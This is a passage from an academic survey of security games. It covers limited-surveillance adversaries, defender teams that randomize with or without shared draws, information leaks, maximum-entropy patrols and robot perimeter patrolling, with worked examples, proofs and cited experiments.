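To tailor a policy, An and colleagues list every record the adversary could have after $k$ sightings and work out which target it would strike given each one. They then search for the deployment odds that give the team the highest average payoff. The problem is nonconvex, so the policy they find may not be the best, but restarting the search from different points gave similar results.

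Tests of the method used 100 random general-sum games with five targets, one guard and payoffs from −100 to 100. The table shows how much the team loses on average by planning for the wrong number of sightings instead of the right one.

| Actual sightings | Planned for 1 | Planned for 5 | Planned for 10 | Planned for full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
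| 10 | 41.0 | 21.7 | 0 | 26.2 |

Planning for full knowledge was usually the team's worst mistake, but severely underestimating the adversary, by planning for one sighting when it had ten, was worse. Overestimating the number of sightings hurt the team less than underestimating it by the same amount. An and colleagues found similar gains from tailoring the plan to the number of sightings, using payoffs from Los Angeles International Airport, where one dog team covers eight terminals.

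The size of these gains depends heavily on the prior. In the standard set-up, the adversary starts with 11 imaginary sightings of each of the five deployments, or 55 in all. If it saw the same target guarded ten days running, it would estimate that target's coverage at only 21/65, or 32%. Such an adversary learns little from its sightings, and a team that knows the prior can largely predict where it will strike. The advantage of tailoring was smaller when the adversary based its prior on a calculation of how a sensible defender would behave.

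### Adversaries that decide when to stop watching

A team can rarely know how many sightings its adversary will have. In 2013, An, Brown and colleagues, in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, replaced the fixed number with a cost $\lambda$ for each sighting, which stands for delay and the risk of capture. After each sighting, the adversary compares attacking now with paying for another look. If $o$ is its record so far, $k$ is the length of the record and $U(o)$ is what it expects from its best target, then the value of its position is

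$$V(o) = \max\Big\{\, U(o) - \lambda k,\ \ \sum_A \Pr(A \mid o)\, V(o + A) \Big\},$$

where $o + A$ is the record after one more sighting, of deployment $A$.

Each new sighting shifts the adversary's estimate less than the one before, but lowers its payoff by the same amount, $\lambda$. An and colleagues prove that one more sighting can raise the adversary's expected payoff by at most $M/(W+k+1)$, where $M$ is the most that covering any target can reduce the adversary's payoff. Once this bound falls below $\lambda$, the adversary attacks. The number of sightings is therefore finite, and the team can solve the problem by working backwards from the longest possible record.

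The limit is often well above the number of sightings the adversary would choose to make. In the three-target example, with one imaginary sighting of each deployment and a cost of 0.5 per sighting, the limit is nine, but the adversary would not watch at all. It already expects a gain of 2 from the target worth 6, and by its own beliefs, even perfect knowledge of the policy would raise its expected gain only to about 2.43. That increase of about 0.43 is less than the cost of one sighting.

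The experiments used 20 random games with five targets, one guard, payoffs between −10 and 10, and costs from 0.2 to 0.6 per sighting. The team did best with the policy designed for an adversary that chooses when to stop observing, second best with the 2012 method, and worst when it planned for an adversary with full knowledge. This order did not change when the team overestimated the cost by up to 0.2. An and colleagues did not test underestimates, because games with low costs took too long to solve.

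In both sets of experiments, the simulated adversary behaves exactly as the best-performing policy assumes, so its advantage is unsurprising. The tests in which the team misjudges the adversary are more informative, but they vary only the number of sightings or their cost, and the team always knows the prior.

### Planning for full knowledge in zero-sum games

Under the optimal policy for the three targets, an adversary gains 1 on average whether it has two sightings or two hundred, although the number of sightings may change which target it chooses. This is not true of other policies. If one agent stays on the target worth 6 and the other tosses a fair coin to choose between the remaining two, an adversary that relies on observed frequencies gains 1.25 on average after one sighting and nearly 1.5 after many.

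In a zero-sum game, a team that uses the optimal policy and ignores the limit on surveillance gives up only what it might have gained by exploiting the adversary's mistakes.

In the example, the team gains very little by adapting its policy to an adversary with few sightings. Against an adversary that predicts from observed frequencies and has one sighting, the optimal policy for full knowledge is still the best. With two sightings, the best policy leaves the three targets empty about 12%, 27% and 61% of the time and reduces the loss from 1 to 0.94. The table shows the team's average loss under this policy and two others against three adversaries. The Bayesian adversary starts with one imaginary sighting of each deployment and breaks ties in the team's favour.

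| Policy | Bayesian, one sighting | Frequencies, two sightings | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents fixed on 6 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tailored to frequencies and two sightings | 0.72 | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| Optimal for full knowledge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Blum and colleagues prove a general limit on what tailoring can gain. Suppose the team has $m$ agents that can each cover at most $d$ targets at once, and scale the payoffs to lie between −1 and 1. Let $S_k$ be the best policy against an adversary with exactly $k$ sightings, and $S_\infty$ the best policy against full knowledge. If the adversary has $k$ sightings and goes by frequencies, the team's expected payoff from $S_k$ exceeds its payoff from $S_\infty$ by at most

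$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mdk)}{k}}\right).$$

The proof compares both policies with $V$, the payoff that $S_\infty$ guarantees.

1. Against an adversary with $k$ sightings, $S_\infty$ earns at least $V$, because the game is zero-sum.
2. In $k$ sightings, the adversary can see at most $mdk$ different targets covered. Among the $mdk+1$ targets that it would most like to find empty, there is at least one it has never seen covered, and it has no reason to strike anything further down the list. The total number of targets therefore does not matter.
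3. Suppose the team uses $S_k$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws can stray, the chance that a given target's observed coverage falls short of its true coverage by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 k}$. With $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(mdk+1)/k}$, the chance that this happens to any of the $mdk+1$ targets is at most $1/(mdk+1)$.
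4. Otherwise the adversary's estimate is nearly right for the target it strikes. If the observed frequencies were the real policy, the team could earn no more than $V$, since no policy does better against an adversary that knows it. The true coverage of that target is at most $\varepsilon$ higher, which is worth at most $2\varepsilon$ to the team.

Adding the two cases gives a maximum gain of $2\sqrt{\ln(mdk+1)/k} + 2/(mdk+1)$. If the team can only approximate $S_\infty$, this maximum can grow by the approximation error.

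With these constants, the guarantee is weak when the adversary has few sightings. For two agents that each cover one target, it limits the gain from tailoring to about 0.91 after 20 sightings and 0.47 after 100, on a scale only 2 units wide. The three-target example suggests that actual gains can be far smaller.

Blum and colleagues also show that the limit on the team's gain cannot shrink much faster than $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of sightings. In their example, half the targets have high stakes and half have very low stakes, and the team can cover either half at once. If the team plans for an adversary with full knowledge, it covers each half equally often and breaks even. If the adversary has only $k$ sightings, the team can cover the high-stakes half slightly more often. The adversary usually notices and strikes the low-stakes half. About 16% of the time, its sightings mislead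 it into striking the high-stakes half, where the team now has the better odds. The team gains roughly $0.16/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.016 after 100 sightings.

The gap can approach 1/2 if the team can cover a very large number of targets relative to the number of sightings. Suppose three guards protect 300 equally valuable targets, and the team earns 1 if it catches the adversary and 0 otherwise. If the team plans for an adversary with full knowledge, it covers each target 1% of the time. If the adversary gets only two sightings, the team can rotate at random among four deployments that cover six of the targets, with each of the six covered in exactly two deployments. Whichever two sightings the adversary gets, at least one of the six is unguarded in both. If the adversary breaks ties in favour of these six, it strikes one of them and the team catches it half the time. In general, the construction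 for $k$ sightings requires $2md \ge \binom{2k}{k}$, where $md$ is the number of targets the team can cover at once. For ten sightings, that is more than 92,000 targets.

### When the payoffs are general-sum

The guarantee fails in general-sum games because a mistaken adversary may choose a target that is worse for the team. Blum and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets that matter. The adversary gains 1 from striking either target if it is empty and nothing if it is covered. If the adversary strikes the first target, the team gets 1 if it is covered and 0 if it is empty. If it strikes the second, the team gets 0 if it is covered and −1 if it is empty. If the guard divides its time equally between them, an adversary that knows the policy is indifferent. Assuming it breaks the tie in the team's favour, it strikes the first target and the team averages 0.5.

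An adversary with an odd number of sightings always sees one target covered less often than the other. It is equally likely to be either, so the team averages 0 however long the adversary watches. If the guard spends slightly less than half its time at the first target, an adversary with enough sightings will almost always strike there, and the team gets nearly 0.5. (The paper prints the shift with the opposite sign, which would send the adversary to the second target.)

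Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, show that this weakness is common. They prove that if the leader has two actions and its payoff jumps at the best mix of them, committing to that mix gives an expected payoff that stays below the full-knowledge payoff by an amount that does not vanish as sightings accumulate. They fix this by moving the policy slightly away from the point where the adversary is indifferent, and further away when the adversary has fewer sightings. Once sightings sufficiently outnumber targets, the shortfall after $k$ sightings shrinks at nearly the rate $1/\sqrt{k}$. They also prove that no policy can beat the full-knowledge payoff by more than order $1/\sqrt{k}$.

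In their simulations of random security games with five targets, the shifted policy did much better on average than the unshifted one, even after very many sightings. The shift takes almost no extra computation once the team has the full-knowledge policy. Neither paper by An and colleagues includes such a shifted policy in its comparisons, so it is unclear how much of their reported gain requires full tailoring.

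### Assumptions that decide between the two approaches

Blum and colleagues note that An and colleagues' experiments use general-sum games, so the results do not contradict the theorem. The adversary's prior also matters, even in a zero-sum game. In the three-target game, which is zero-sum, the fixed deployment beats the optimal policy by one unit against the Bayesian adversary with one sighting. The theorem does not limit this gain because it assumes an adversary with no prior.

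Tailoring therefore helps a team most when it has good evidence of what the adversary believed before watching and how long the adversary watched. Without that evidence, the full-knowledge policy is safer in a zero-sum game, and a slightly shifted version of it is safer in a general-sum game.

Both approaches also need independent draws. Suppose the team with three targets replaced its die with a fixed six-day rotation that used each deployment as often as before. An adversary that recognised the rotation could wait for the day when the target worth 6 was empty. An adversary that sees part of today's deployment, or an intruder with a model trained to predict a patrol's next move, undermines the guarantee in a similar way. Tailoring is also harder because people misjudge probabilities even when they have seen the frequencies. The sightings must also be genuine, unlike those in Kouam and Rass's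 model of network defence, where the defender plants misleading traces to shape the attacker's Dirichlet belief.

An and colleagues defend the assumption of an unchanging policy by arguing that a team does not know when an adversary is watching, so it cannot time a change to exploit the surveillance. But if the two meet repeatedly, the team can gain by changing its policy, even in a zero-sum game. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, study an opponent that gradually shifts towards the actions that would have done best so far. If the opponent adjusts continuously, an unchanging policy is optimal. If it adjusts only between rounds, the other player can often do better by alternating between two policies that average out to the optimal unchanging one, because the opponent always reacts to the previous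 round. The three-target game meets their condition for such a gain.

In general-sum games, the gains from changing policy over time can be larger. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) describes earlier results on no-regret learners, which in the long run do about as well as they would have with the best single action. A player can secure at least the Stackelberg payoff against any such learner with a fixed policy, but can earn much more against some of them by varying it.

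A more careful learner removes this advantage. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) considers an adversary whose forecasts are calibrated, meaning that across the occasions when its forecasts lead it to strike a given target, the average forecast matches the average policy the team used. The paper proves that no sequence of policies can earn the team more than the Stackelberg payoff in the long run against such an adversary. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) simulates a leader that first rewards a learner for choosing one action and then switches to a policy that exploits the habit. When the learner tested for a change of policy, it escaped exploitation within three rounds, and the leader did slightly worse than if it had kept to the standard Stackelberg policy.

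## Theory of several agents randomizing together

The optimal policy for the targets worth 6, 3 and 2 relies on a die that both agents can read. If the agents lose contact or answer to different organisations, each has to make its own random choice, and both may choose the same target.

### Shared and independent draws

With a shared die, the agents cover the three targets with probabilities 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2, and the team loses 1 on average. Suppose each agent instead rolls a private die and goes to each target with half of those probabilities (5/12, 1/3 and 1/4). Both agents miss the target worth 6 with probability $(7/12)^2$, or about 0.34, so an adversary that strikes it gains about 2.04 on average, which is more than the 2 the team would lose if the agents never moved.

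The agents can do better with odds that allow for overlap. If each goes to target $i$ with probability $p_i$, the target is empty with probability $(1-p_i)^2$. The best odds again make the three expected losses equal:

$$6(1-p_1)^2 = 3(1-p_2)^2 = 2(1-p_3)^2 = L .$$

So $1-p_i = \sqrt{L/v_i}$, where $v_i$ is the target's value. An agent's three probabilities add up to 1, so the three values of $1-p_i$ add up to 2:

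$$\sqrt{L}\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right) = 2 .$$

This gives $L \approx 1.40$, with each agent spending about 52%, 32% and 16% of its time at the three targets. The team would lose only 1.2 if one agent stayed at the target worth 6 and the other randomized, and this policy needs no shared randomness.

Dividing the targets between the agents is better still. Let the first agent choose between the targets worth 6 and 2, and the second between those worth 3 and 2. If the first goes to the target worth 6 with probability $a$, and the second to the target worth 3 with probability $b$, the target worth 2 is empty with probability $ab$. Equal losses now require

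$$6(1-a) = 3(1-b) = 2ab = L .$$

Substituting $a = 1-L/6$ and $b = 1-L/3$ into the last part gives $L^2 - 18L + 18 = 0$, so $L = 9-\sqrt{63} \approx 1.06$. The first agent spends about 82% of its time at the target worth 6, and the second about 65% at the target worth 3. No pair of independent policies does better.

The extra loss comes entirely from the agents choosing the same target. When the three losses are equal, the targets are empty with probabilities $L/6$, $L/3$ and $L/2$, which add up to $L$. One target is empty when the agents choose different targets and two are empty when they choose the same one, so $L$ equals 1 plus the chance of an overlap. That chance is about 40% when the agents use the same independent policy, and 6% when they divide the targets.

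The agents can also avoid overlap without a shared die if the second can see where the first has gone. Suppose the first goes to the target worth 6 two thirds of the time and the target worth 3 otherwise, and the second tosses a fair coin to choose between the two remaining targets. The coverage probabilities are then 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2, the same as with the shared die. Alternatively, the agents could roll the die for every day of a mission before they leave and carry the list of results with them, as long as the adversary never obtains it.

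### Team-maxmin equilibrium

The policy with divided roles is an example of a team-maxmin equilibrium, a concept from von Stengel and Koller's *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997). The teammates share a goal but randomize independently, and they choose their probabilities to maximize the payoff they can guarantee against an adversary. In *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016), Basilico, Celli and colleagues suggest using it in security problems where one planner controls several resources that cannot communicate. They note that such an equilibrium always exists and is unique except in degenerate cases.

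Independent agents are both less effective and harder to plan for. The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) compare teams that never communicate, teams that communicate only before play, and teams that can also talk privately during play. From each case to the next, the team's payoff rises and the computation gets easier. When agents draw separately, the chance that a target is empty is a product of their probabilities, such as $ab$ above, so the linear programs that work for a shared draw no longer apply.

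Without a shared die, the agents' loss also depends on who commits first. If the adversary commits first, it can secure a gain of only 1, and the agents need no shared die because they can respond with a fixed pair. If independent agents commit first, they lose 1.06. With a shared die, the loss is 1 whichever side commits first.

When a team knows nothing about the adversary's payoffs, it can make its policy as random as possible while keeping the expected reward above a chosen minimum. *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri et al., 2006) presents this method and measures randomness by entropy, which is highest when every option is equally likely.

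The team's loss depends heavily on the choice of floor. Suppose the three-target team must cover an average value of at least 8 out of the total of 11. The shared draw with the highest entropy loses about 1.09 to an adversary that knows the odds. With a floor of 7, that draw uses every pair equally often and loses 2. With a floor of 9, the agents must always cover the targets worth 6 and 3, and the team also loses 2. A team that knows nothing about its adversary has no obvious way to tell which floor is best.

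### Recent work on teams without a shared draw

How much agents lose by randomizing separately depends on what happens when their choices conflict. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots moving an object through a sliding door. In each round, the adversary opens the left or right side, and each robot pushes left or right. If both push towards the open side, they succeed. If both push towards the closed side, they can try again. If they push in different directions, the object breaks.

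Robots that share a coin the adversary cannot see always push together, so they eventually succeed. With separate fair coins, they succeed in a given round with probability 1/4, try again with probability 1/4 and break the object with probability 1/2. Their overall chance of success is therefore 1/3, and no policy in which the robots randomize independently can guarantee more.

A team without shared randomness can sometimes make up for it by being patient. In *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026), two robots need to get one of them through a guarded door. The adversary scans one robot in each round. A robot that tries to cross alone succeeds if the adversary is scanning the other one, and can try again if not. If both try to cross at once, they get stuck and fail.

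Suppose each robot crosses with a small probability $\varepsilon$ in each round. One crosses alone and unscanned with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, while both cross with probability $\varepsilon^2$. The robots' overall chance of success is therefore $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, they succeed 99% of the time, but they take 100 rounds on average to succeed or fail. A team guarding targets cannot wait this long, because the adversary can strike on any day its agents hold back.

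Both papers show that planning is harder when agents randomize independently. If the agents share a source of randomness, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether they can reach a goal with probability 1, or with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Without a shared source, both problems are NP-complete, even though the agents have the same goal.

A source of randomness can also be shared by only part of a team. In *Dicey Games*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) consider three teammates who each say heads or tails, and who win if all three match the adversary's choice. They win with probability 1/8 if they draw independently, 1/4 if only two of them share a source of randomness, and 1/2 if all three do.

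If instead each pair of teammates shares a separate random number between 0 and 1, each player sees two of the three numbers. The best rule is to say heads if both numbers are at least some threshold $\alpha$, and tails otherwise. All three say heads if every number is at least $\alpha$, and all three say tails if at least two numbers are below it. Making these events equally likely gives

$$(1-\alpha)^3 = 3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3 ,$$

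so $\alpha \approx 0.347$ and the team wins with probability about 0.278. Private links between pairs therefore help, but much less than one source that the whole team can see.

Teams that meet the same adversary repeatedly can learn to avoid overlap. *Distributed Equilibrium-Seeking in Target Coverage Games via Self-Configurable Networks under Limited Communication* (Bhargav, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies sensors that each choose a direction to face while an attacker repositions the targets. Each sensor can listen to only a few others. It learns to listen to those whose views overlap most with its own, and learns which directions add most to what those neighbours already cover.

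In simulations with 16 possible directions and between one and three neighbours per sensor, the sensors covered more with this method than when they listened to the nearest sensors or to random ones, and about as much as when they listened to every sensor in range. The simulations ran for 10,000 rounds, far more than most teams would get against a real intruder. The theoretical guarantee also weakens as the sensors' views overlap more, and it becomes vacuous if some sensor can add nothing to what the rest cover.

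### Defenders that plan separately

Separate organisations can have the same problem even when they can communicate. Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues (2013), in *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, point out that the Coast Guard and police departments each schedule their own boats at ports such as New York. To measure the loss from drawing independently, Jiang and colleagues shift the payoffs so that the worst outcome is worth zero, then divide the defenders' payoff under the best shared draw by their payoff under the best independent draws. The largest value of this ratio over a class of games is the price of miscoordination. On that scale, the three-target team earns 5 with a shared die and 4.94 without one, a ratio of only 1.013.

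The ratio can be much larger. Suppose one boat can guard the first or second of three targets, and another can guard the second or third. The attacker values the second target so highly that the defenders must guard it all the time. With a shared draw, the boats take turns there, and each outer target has a guard half the time. Without a shared draw, neither boat can leave the second target unless the other is certain to be there. One boat must therefore stay permanently, and one outer target never has a guard. If an attack on an outer target is worth $x$ to the defenders when they guard it and 1 when they do not, they get $(1+x)/2$ with a shared draw and 1 without it. The ratio is $(1+x)/2$, which has no upper limit because $x$ can be as large as we like.

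When all targets are identical, the ratio is at most $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58. To prove this, Jiang and colleagues start with the best shared plan, in which no two defenders ever need to cover the same target. Each defender keeps its part of the plan but draws it independently. If defender $i$ covers a target with probability $c_i$ and these probabilities add up to $c$, the target's coverage is now

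$$1-\prod_i (1-c_i) \;\ge\; 1-e^{-c} \;\ge\; \left(1-\tfrac1e\right)c .$$

Every target therefore keeps at least 63% of its original coverage. Jiang and colleagues also construct games with identical targets in which the ratio gets arbitrarily close to a value of at least 4/3, so the price of miscoordination is between 4/3 and 1.58.

These bounds assume that the defenders choose their probabilities together, even though each then randomizes independently. If they plan one after another, each ignoring the defenders who plan later, they can do worse. In the three-target example, the first agent would use the best policy for a single guard, which leaves an expected loss of 2 at every target. The second agent would then divide its time equally and reduce the loss to 4/3, compared with 1.06 for independent agents that divide the targets sensibly.

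Planning in sequence can be arbitrarily worse than planning jointly, even when all targets are identical. Suppose each of two defenders can protect either its own group of $k$ targets at once or any single target in the other group. They could protect every target if each covered its own group. But the first defender, planning alone, also tries to protect the other group, and so covers each target with probability only $1/(k+1)$. The second does the same, so no target's coverage exceeds $2/(k+1)$.

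Jiang and colleagues simulated two patrol boats on a map of the port of Boston, with 100 random sets of payoffs for each of two kinds of target. When the targets had similar values, the shared draw earned at most 4% more on average than the best independent draws, but up to 75% more than planning in the worse order. When the attacker cared far more about the targets between the two boats' bases, these figures rose to 43% and 235%. The advantage was smaller when patrols were so short that the boats' routes rarely overlapped, and when patrols were long enough to protect every target. These results suggest that agencies which will not merge their schedules could gain a lot by agreeing who covers what.

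Defenders may also value the targets differently. *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) studies this case, with defenders that choose their policies simultaneously and can each send resources anywhere. A defender may gain by reducing cover at a target that matters more to another defender, so that the attacker goes there.

The usual assumption that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour fails here, since the defenders may want ties broken in different ways. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge therefore assume that each defender expects the attacker to break ties in the way worst for that defender. A set of policies from which no defender wants to deviate may then not exist, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. However, if every defender prefers each attack to fail, there are always policies from which no defender can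 gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating, and these can be approximated in polynomial time. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge leave open how much protection the defenders lose through their disagreement.

### What one visible target reveals

A shared draw has a drawback, because an adversary that sees one agent's position learns something about the others' positions. Suppose the adversary can check any one target for a guard before choosing where to strike, and it checks the target worth 6. The three-target team covers the targets worth 6 and 3 with probability 1/2, those worth 6 and 2 with probability 1/3, and those worth 3 and 2 with probability 1/6.

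1. With probability 1/6 the target is empty. The adversary strikes it and gains 6, which contributes 1 to its average gain.
2. With probability 5/6 the target has a guard. The other agent is then at the target worth 3 with probability 3/5 and at the target worth 2 with probability 2/5. Striking the target worth 2 gains $2 \times 3/5 = 1.2$ on average, and striking the target worth 3 gains $3 \times 2/5 = 1.2$. Either choice contributes $5/6 \times 1.2 = 1$.

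The expected loss is therefore 2 instead of 1. Checking either of the other targets gives the same total.

No policy can bring the team's average loss below 2 against such an adversary. Suppose the adversary checks the target worth 6 a third of the time and the target worth 3 the rest of the time. It strikes the target it has checked if that target is empty, and otherwise strikes the target worth 2. This gains at least 2 on average against every possible deployment. The policy with divided roles, in which the agents draw separately, loses about 2.13. Never moving loses only 2, so one look cancels the whole benefit of randomizing. If the look succeeds only with probability $q<1$, randomizing still helps, because the optimal shared draw loses $1+q$.

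In their 2015 paper on information leaks, Xu and colleagues study two versions of this problem. In one, the team knows, for each target, the probability that the adversary will learn whether that target is guarded. In the other, the adversary chooses which target to observe and succeeds with a known probability. In both, the attack is instantaneous, so the team cannot respond once the adversary has looked.

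To plan for such a leak, the team has to choose how often it covers each pair of targets together. $n$ targets form only about $n^2/2$ pairs, but finding the best policy becomes much harder because column generation must now find the deployment whose pairs have the greatest total weight. This is NP-hard even when any agent can go to any target, because it includes the problem of finding the densest group of a given size in a network. It becomes tractable if only a few known targets can leak, since only the pairs that include one of those targets matter.

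### Entropy maximization

A team often does not know which target will leak. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, propose keeping the coverage probabilities $c_i$ that are optimal without a leak, and choosing the most random mix of deployments that produces them. If $p_S$ is the probability of deployment $S$, the team solves

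$$\max_p \; -\sum_S p_S \log p_S \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{S \ni i} p_S = c_i \text{ for every target } i .$$

The solution gives each target a weight and each deployment a probability proportional to the product of the weights of the targets it covers.

This cannot help in the three-target example, where only one mix of pairs produces the optimal coverage. It does help in the earlier example with four targets, two guards and coverage probabilities of 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The weights in that example are about 2.73 for each of the first two targets and 1 for each of the others. The team covers the first two together about 38% of the time, the last two together about 5%, and each of the other four pairs about 14%.

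The table shows the defender's average payoff under this policy, under the simple mix of two deployments, and under the best policy for a team that knows the first target is visible. Xu and colleagues give the last policy in the 2015 paper.

| Policy | Nothing visible | First target visible | Second target visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two deployments only | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Maximum entropy | 0 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
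| Best if the first target is visible | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.44 |

The tailored policy guards the first target every day, so an adversary that looks there learns nothing. But this policy does worst of the three if the adversary can see the second target instead. Maximum entropy gives −0.91 whichever target is visible, and loses nothing if no target is visible. With the same coverage probabilities, even a team that knew the first target was visible could get no more than −0.89.

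The same pattern appeared in the 2017 paper's tests on 20 random zero-sum games, each with 20 targets and six patrollers. The tailored policy did best when the defender knew exactly which target leaked. Maximum entropy did better when the defender knew only roughly which one, or when the attacker had tricked it into expecting a nonexistent leak.

In the 2015 paper's simulations of 20 targets and 10 guards, the best policy for a known leak model roughly halved the damage that leaks caused under the standard method. Maximum entropy did almost as well when any target could leak. With payoffs from Los Angeles International Airport, the best policy left about 65% of the damage. The simulations also tested drawing the guards' positions almost independently, without repeating any position. This covers the targets less well but makes each guard's position less informative, and it beat the standard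 method once the chance of a leak reached 30% to 40%.

Drawing from the maximum-entropy policy is easy when any agent can go to any target. But it requires a weighted count of all possible deployments, which restrictions on movement can make very hard to compute. For patrollers who move between places over time, the 2017 paper proves that the problem is #P-hard even with two time steps. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

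Counting remains tractable in two useful cases. If the number of patrollers is small and fixed, the computer can build up the count one time step at a time. The second case is air marshals who each fly out and back. If two marshals visit the same city and the one who arrives later leaves earlier, they can swap return flights without changing which flights are covered. Each set of covered flights therefore corresponds to exactly one arrangement in which marshals leave each city in the order they arrived, and the computer can count these arrangements efficiently. For other schedules, the 2017 paper offers a faster heuristic that picks deployments in random directions and mixes them to match the required coverage.

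Standard algorithms tend to use few deployments because this saves computation. In simulated air marshal problems with 100 flights, the standard method used 53 deployments on average and the heuristic used 2,199. Out of 100,000 draws from the maximum-entropy policy, 99,997 were different. In these tests, the attacker watched two randomly chosen outbound flights and then attacked a return flight, and the maximum-entropy policy clearly outperformed the standard method. The standard method did worse as each deployment covered a larger share of the flights, because it then needed even fewer deployments. The maximum-entropy policy still requires all marshals' assignments to come from the same draw.

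## Theory of patrol routes that an observer cannot exploit

In the models so far, the team draws each deployment independently of the last. Agents that have to travel between targets cannot do this. If an adversary sees that a robot is ten minutes from a target, it knows the robot cannot return for at least ten minutes. But most attacks also take time, and a patroller that arrives before the attack ends can stop it.

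Suppose the targets worth 6, 3 and 2 stand at the corners of a triangle, one time step apart, and the adversary sees both agents before it strikes. If a strike takes no time, the team still does best to keep its agents at the targets worth 6 and 3, and it loses the target worth 2.

If a strike takes one time step, the agents can move once before it succeeds. On the triangle, any pair of positions can follow any other, so the team can repeat its random draw at every step, and the adversary learns nothing about the next positions from the current ones. The team loses 1 on average, the same as against an adversary that knows only the policy. But if the adversary can wait to see which way the agents set off, it knows the next deployment and the loss is again 2.

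If a strike takes two steps, the team can stop every attack by rotating its agents so that no target stays empty for two consecutive steps. The rotation needs no randomness and works even though the adversary can predict every move.

In this example, randomness helps only when an attack is long enough for the agents to respond but too short for a fixed rotation to stop it.

### Patrol graphs, idleness and attack duration

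*Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Kůr, Musil and Řehák, 2025) defines a patrol graph as a set of locations, some of which are targets, joined by routes with travel times. Each target has an attack duration, the time an attacker must spend there to succeed. The defender wins if a patroller visits the target within that time.

The idleness of a location is the time since a patroller last visited it. Many patrol methods are designed to minimize the worst idleness on the map. Duan and Bullo (2020), in *Markov Chain-Based Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance*, report a result by Chevaleyre that a single robot achieves this by following a shortest closed tour of all the locations at full speed.

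But an observer can time such a tour. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus, 2014) gives the example of four robots moving at one metre per second along a closed fence 100 metres long. If they are evenly spaced and keep going in the same direction, a robot passes each point every 25 seconds, and no other patrol has a lower worst idleness. An intruder that needs 20 seconds to get through can always succeed by starting just after a robot passes. It would always fail if it needed 25 seconds.

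### Robots that turn back on a perimeter

Agmon and colleagues make the fence patrol harder to time by having the robots turn round at random. They divide the perimeter into segments that each take one time step to cross. At every step, the robots all go forward with probability $p$ or all turn round with probability $1-p$, and turning takes one step. The intruder knows $p$, sees where the robots are and which way they face, and enters at the segment where it has the best chance of getting through.

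Suppose there are three empty segments between neighbouring robots, all the robots face clockwise, and an intruder needs two time steps. In the table, segments are counted clockwise from one robot to the next.

| Segment | How a robot can get there in time | Chance of detection | If $p=1$ | If $p=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The robot behind it moves forward | $p$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second | The robot behind it moves forward twice | $p^2$ | 1 | 1/4 |
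| Third | The robot ahead turns round and moves back | $p(1-p)$ | 0 | 1/4 |

Robots that never turn always miss an intruder at the third segment. Detection is least likely at the second segment when $p$ is below 1/2, and at the third when $p$ is above 1/2. The best choice is therefore $p=1/2$, which guarantees a detection chance of at least 1/4 wherever the intruder enters.

The guarantee depends on how quickly the robots can turn. If they could turn and move back one segment in a single step, the chances would be $p$, $p$ and $1-p$, and the best guarantee would double to 1/2.

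For longer gaps, Agmon and colleagues use a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. Each segment has two states, one for each direction of travel. Running the chain for the length of the attack gives the chance of detection at each segment as a polynomial in $p$. The best $p$ lies either where two of these polynomials cross or at the peak of one of them, so a computer needs to check only those points. The computing time grows with the fourth power of the distance between robots.

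With $d$ segments between robots and an attack lasting $t$ steps, the method applies when

$$\frac{d+1}{2} \le t < d .$$

If the attack is too short for either robot to reach some segment in time, the intruder always succeeds there. If it is long enough, robots that never turn catch every intruder. Between these limits, the guaranteed chance of catching the intruder rises as the attack gets longer. With 16 segments between robots, the best probability $p$ of continuing in the same direction was above 0.8 for every attack duration in this range, so the robots should turn back only occasionally.

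The robots also have to stay evenly spaced and turn at the same moment. An intruder is less likely to be detected farther from a robot, so if neighbours move apart, the intruder can choose the wider gap between them. The robots therefore need to use the same random draw to decide when to turn, for example from random number generators that start with the same seed.

An open fence is harder to protect than a closed loop because robots have to go back and forth along it. For the same length and number of robots, the longest time between visits can be almost twice as long. Agmon and colleagues give each robot its own section of the fence and let its probability of turning around depend on where it is.

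The patrols are the best of those in which the robots' next move depends only on their present state. The analysis does not establish whether robots that remember more of their route could do better, and it treats every segment as equally important.

### Speed and unpredictability on a general map

On a map with branching routes, a patroller can do more than go on or turn back. The usual approach, which Duan and Bullo survey, is to give each location fixed probabilities for where the patroller goes next, which makes the route a Markov chain. In the long run, the patroller spends a fraction $\pi_i$ of its steps at location $i$, and if every move takes one step, the average time between visits there is $1/\pi_i$.

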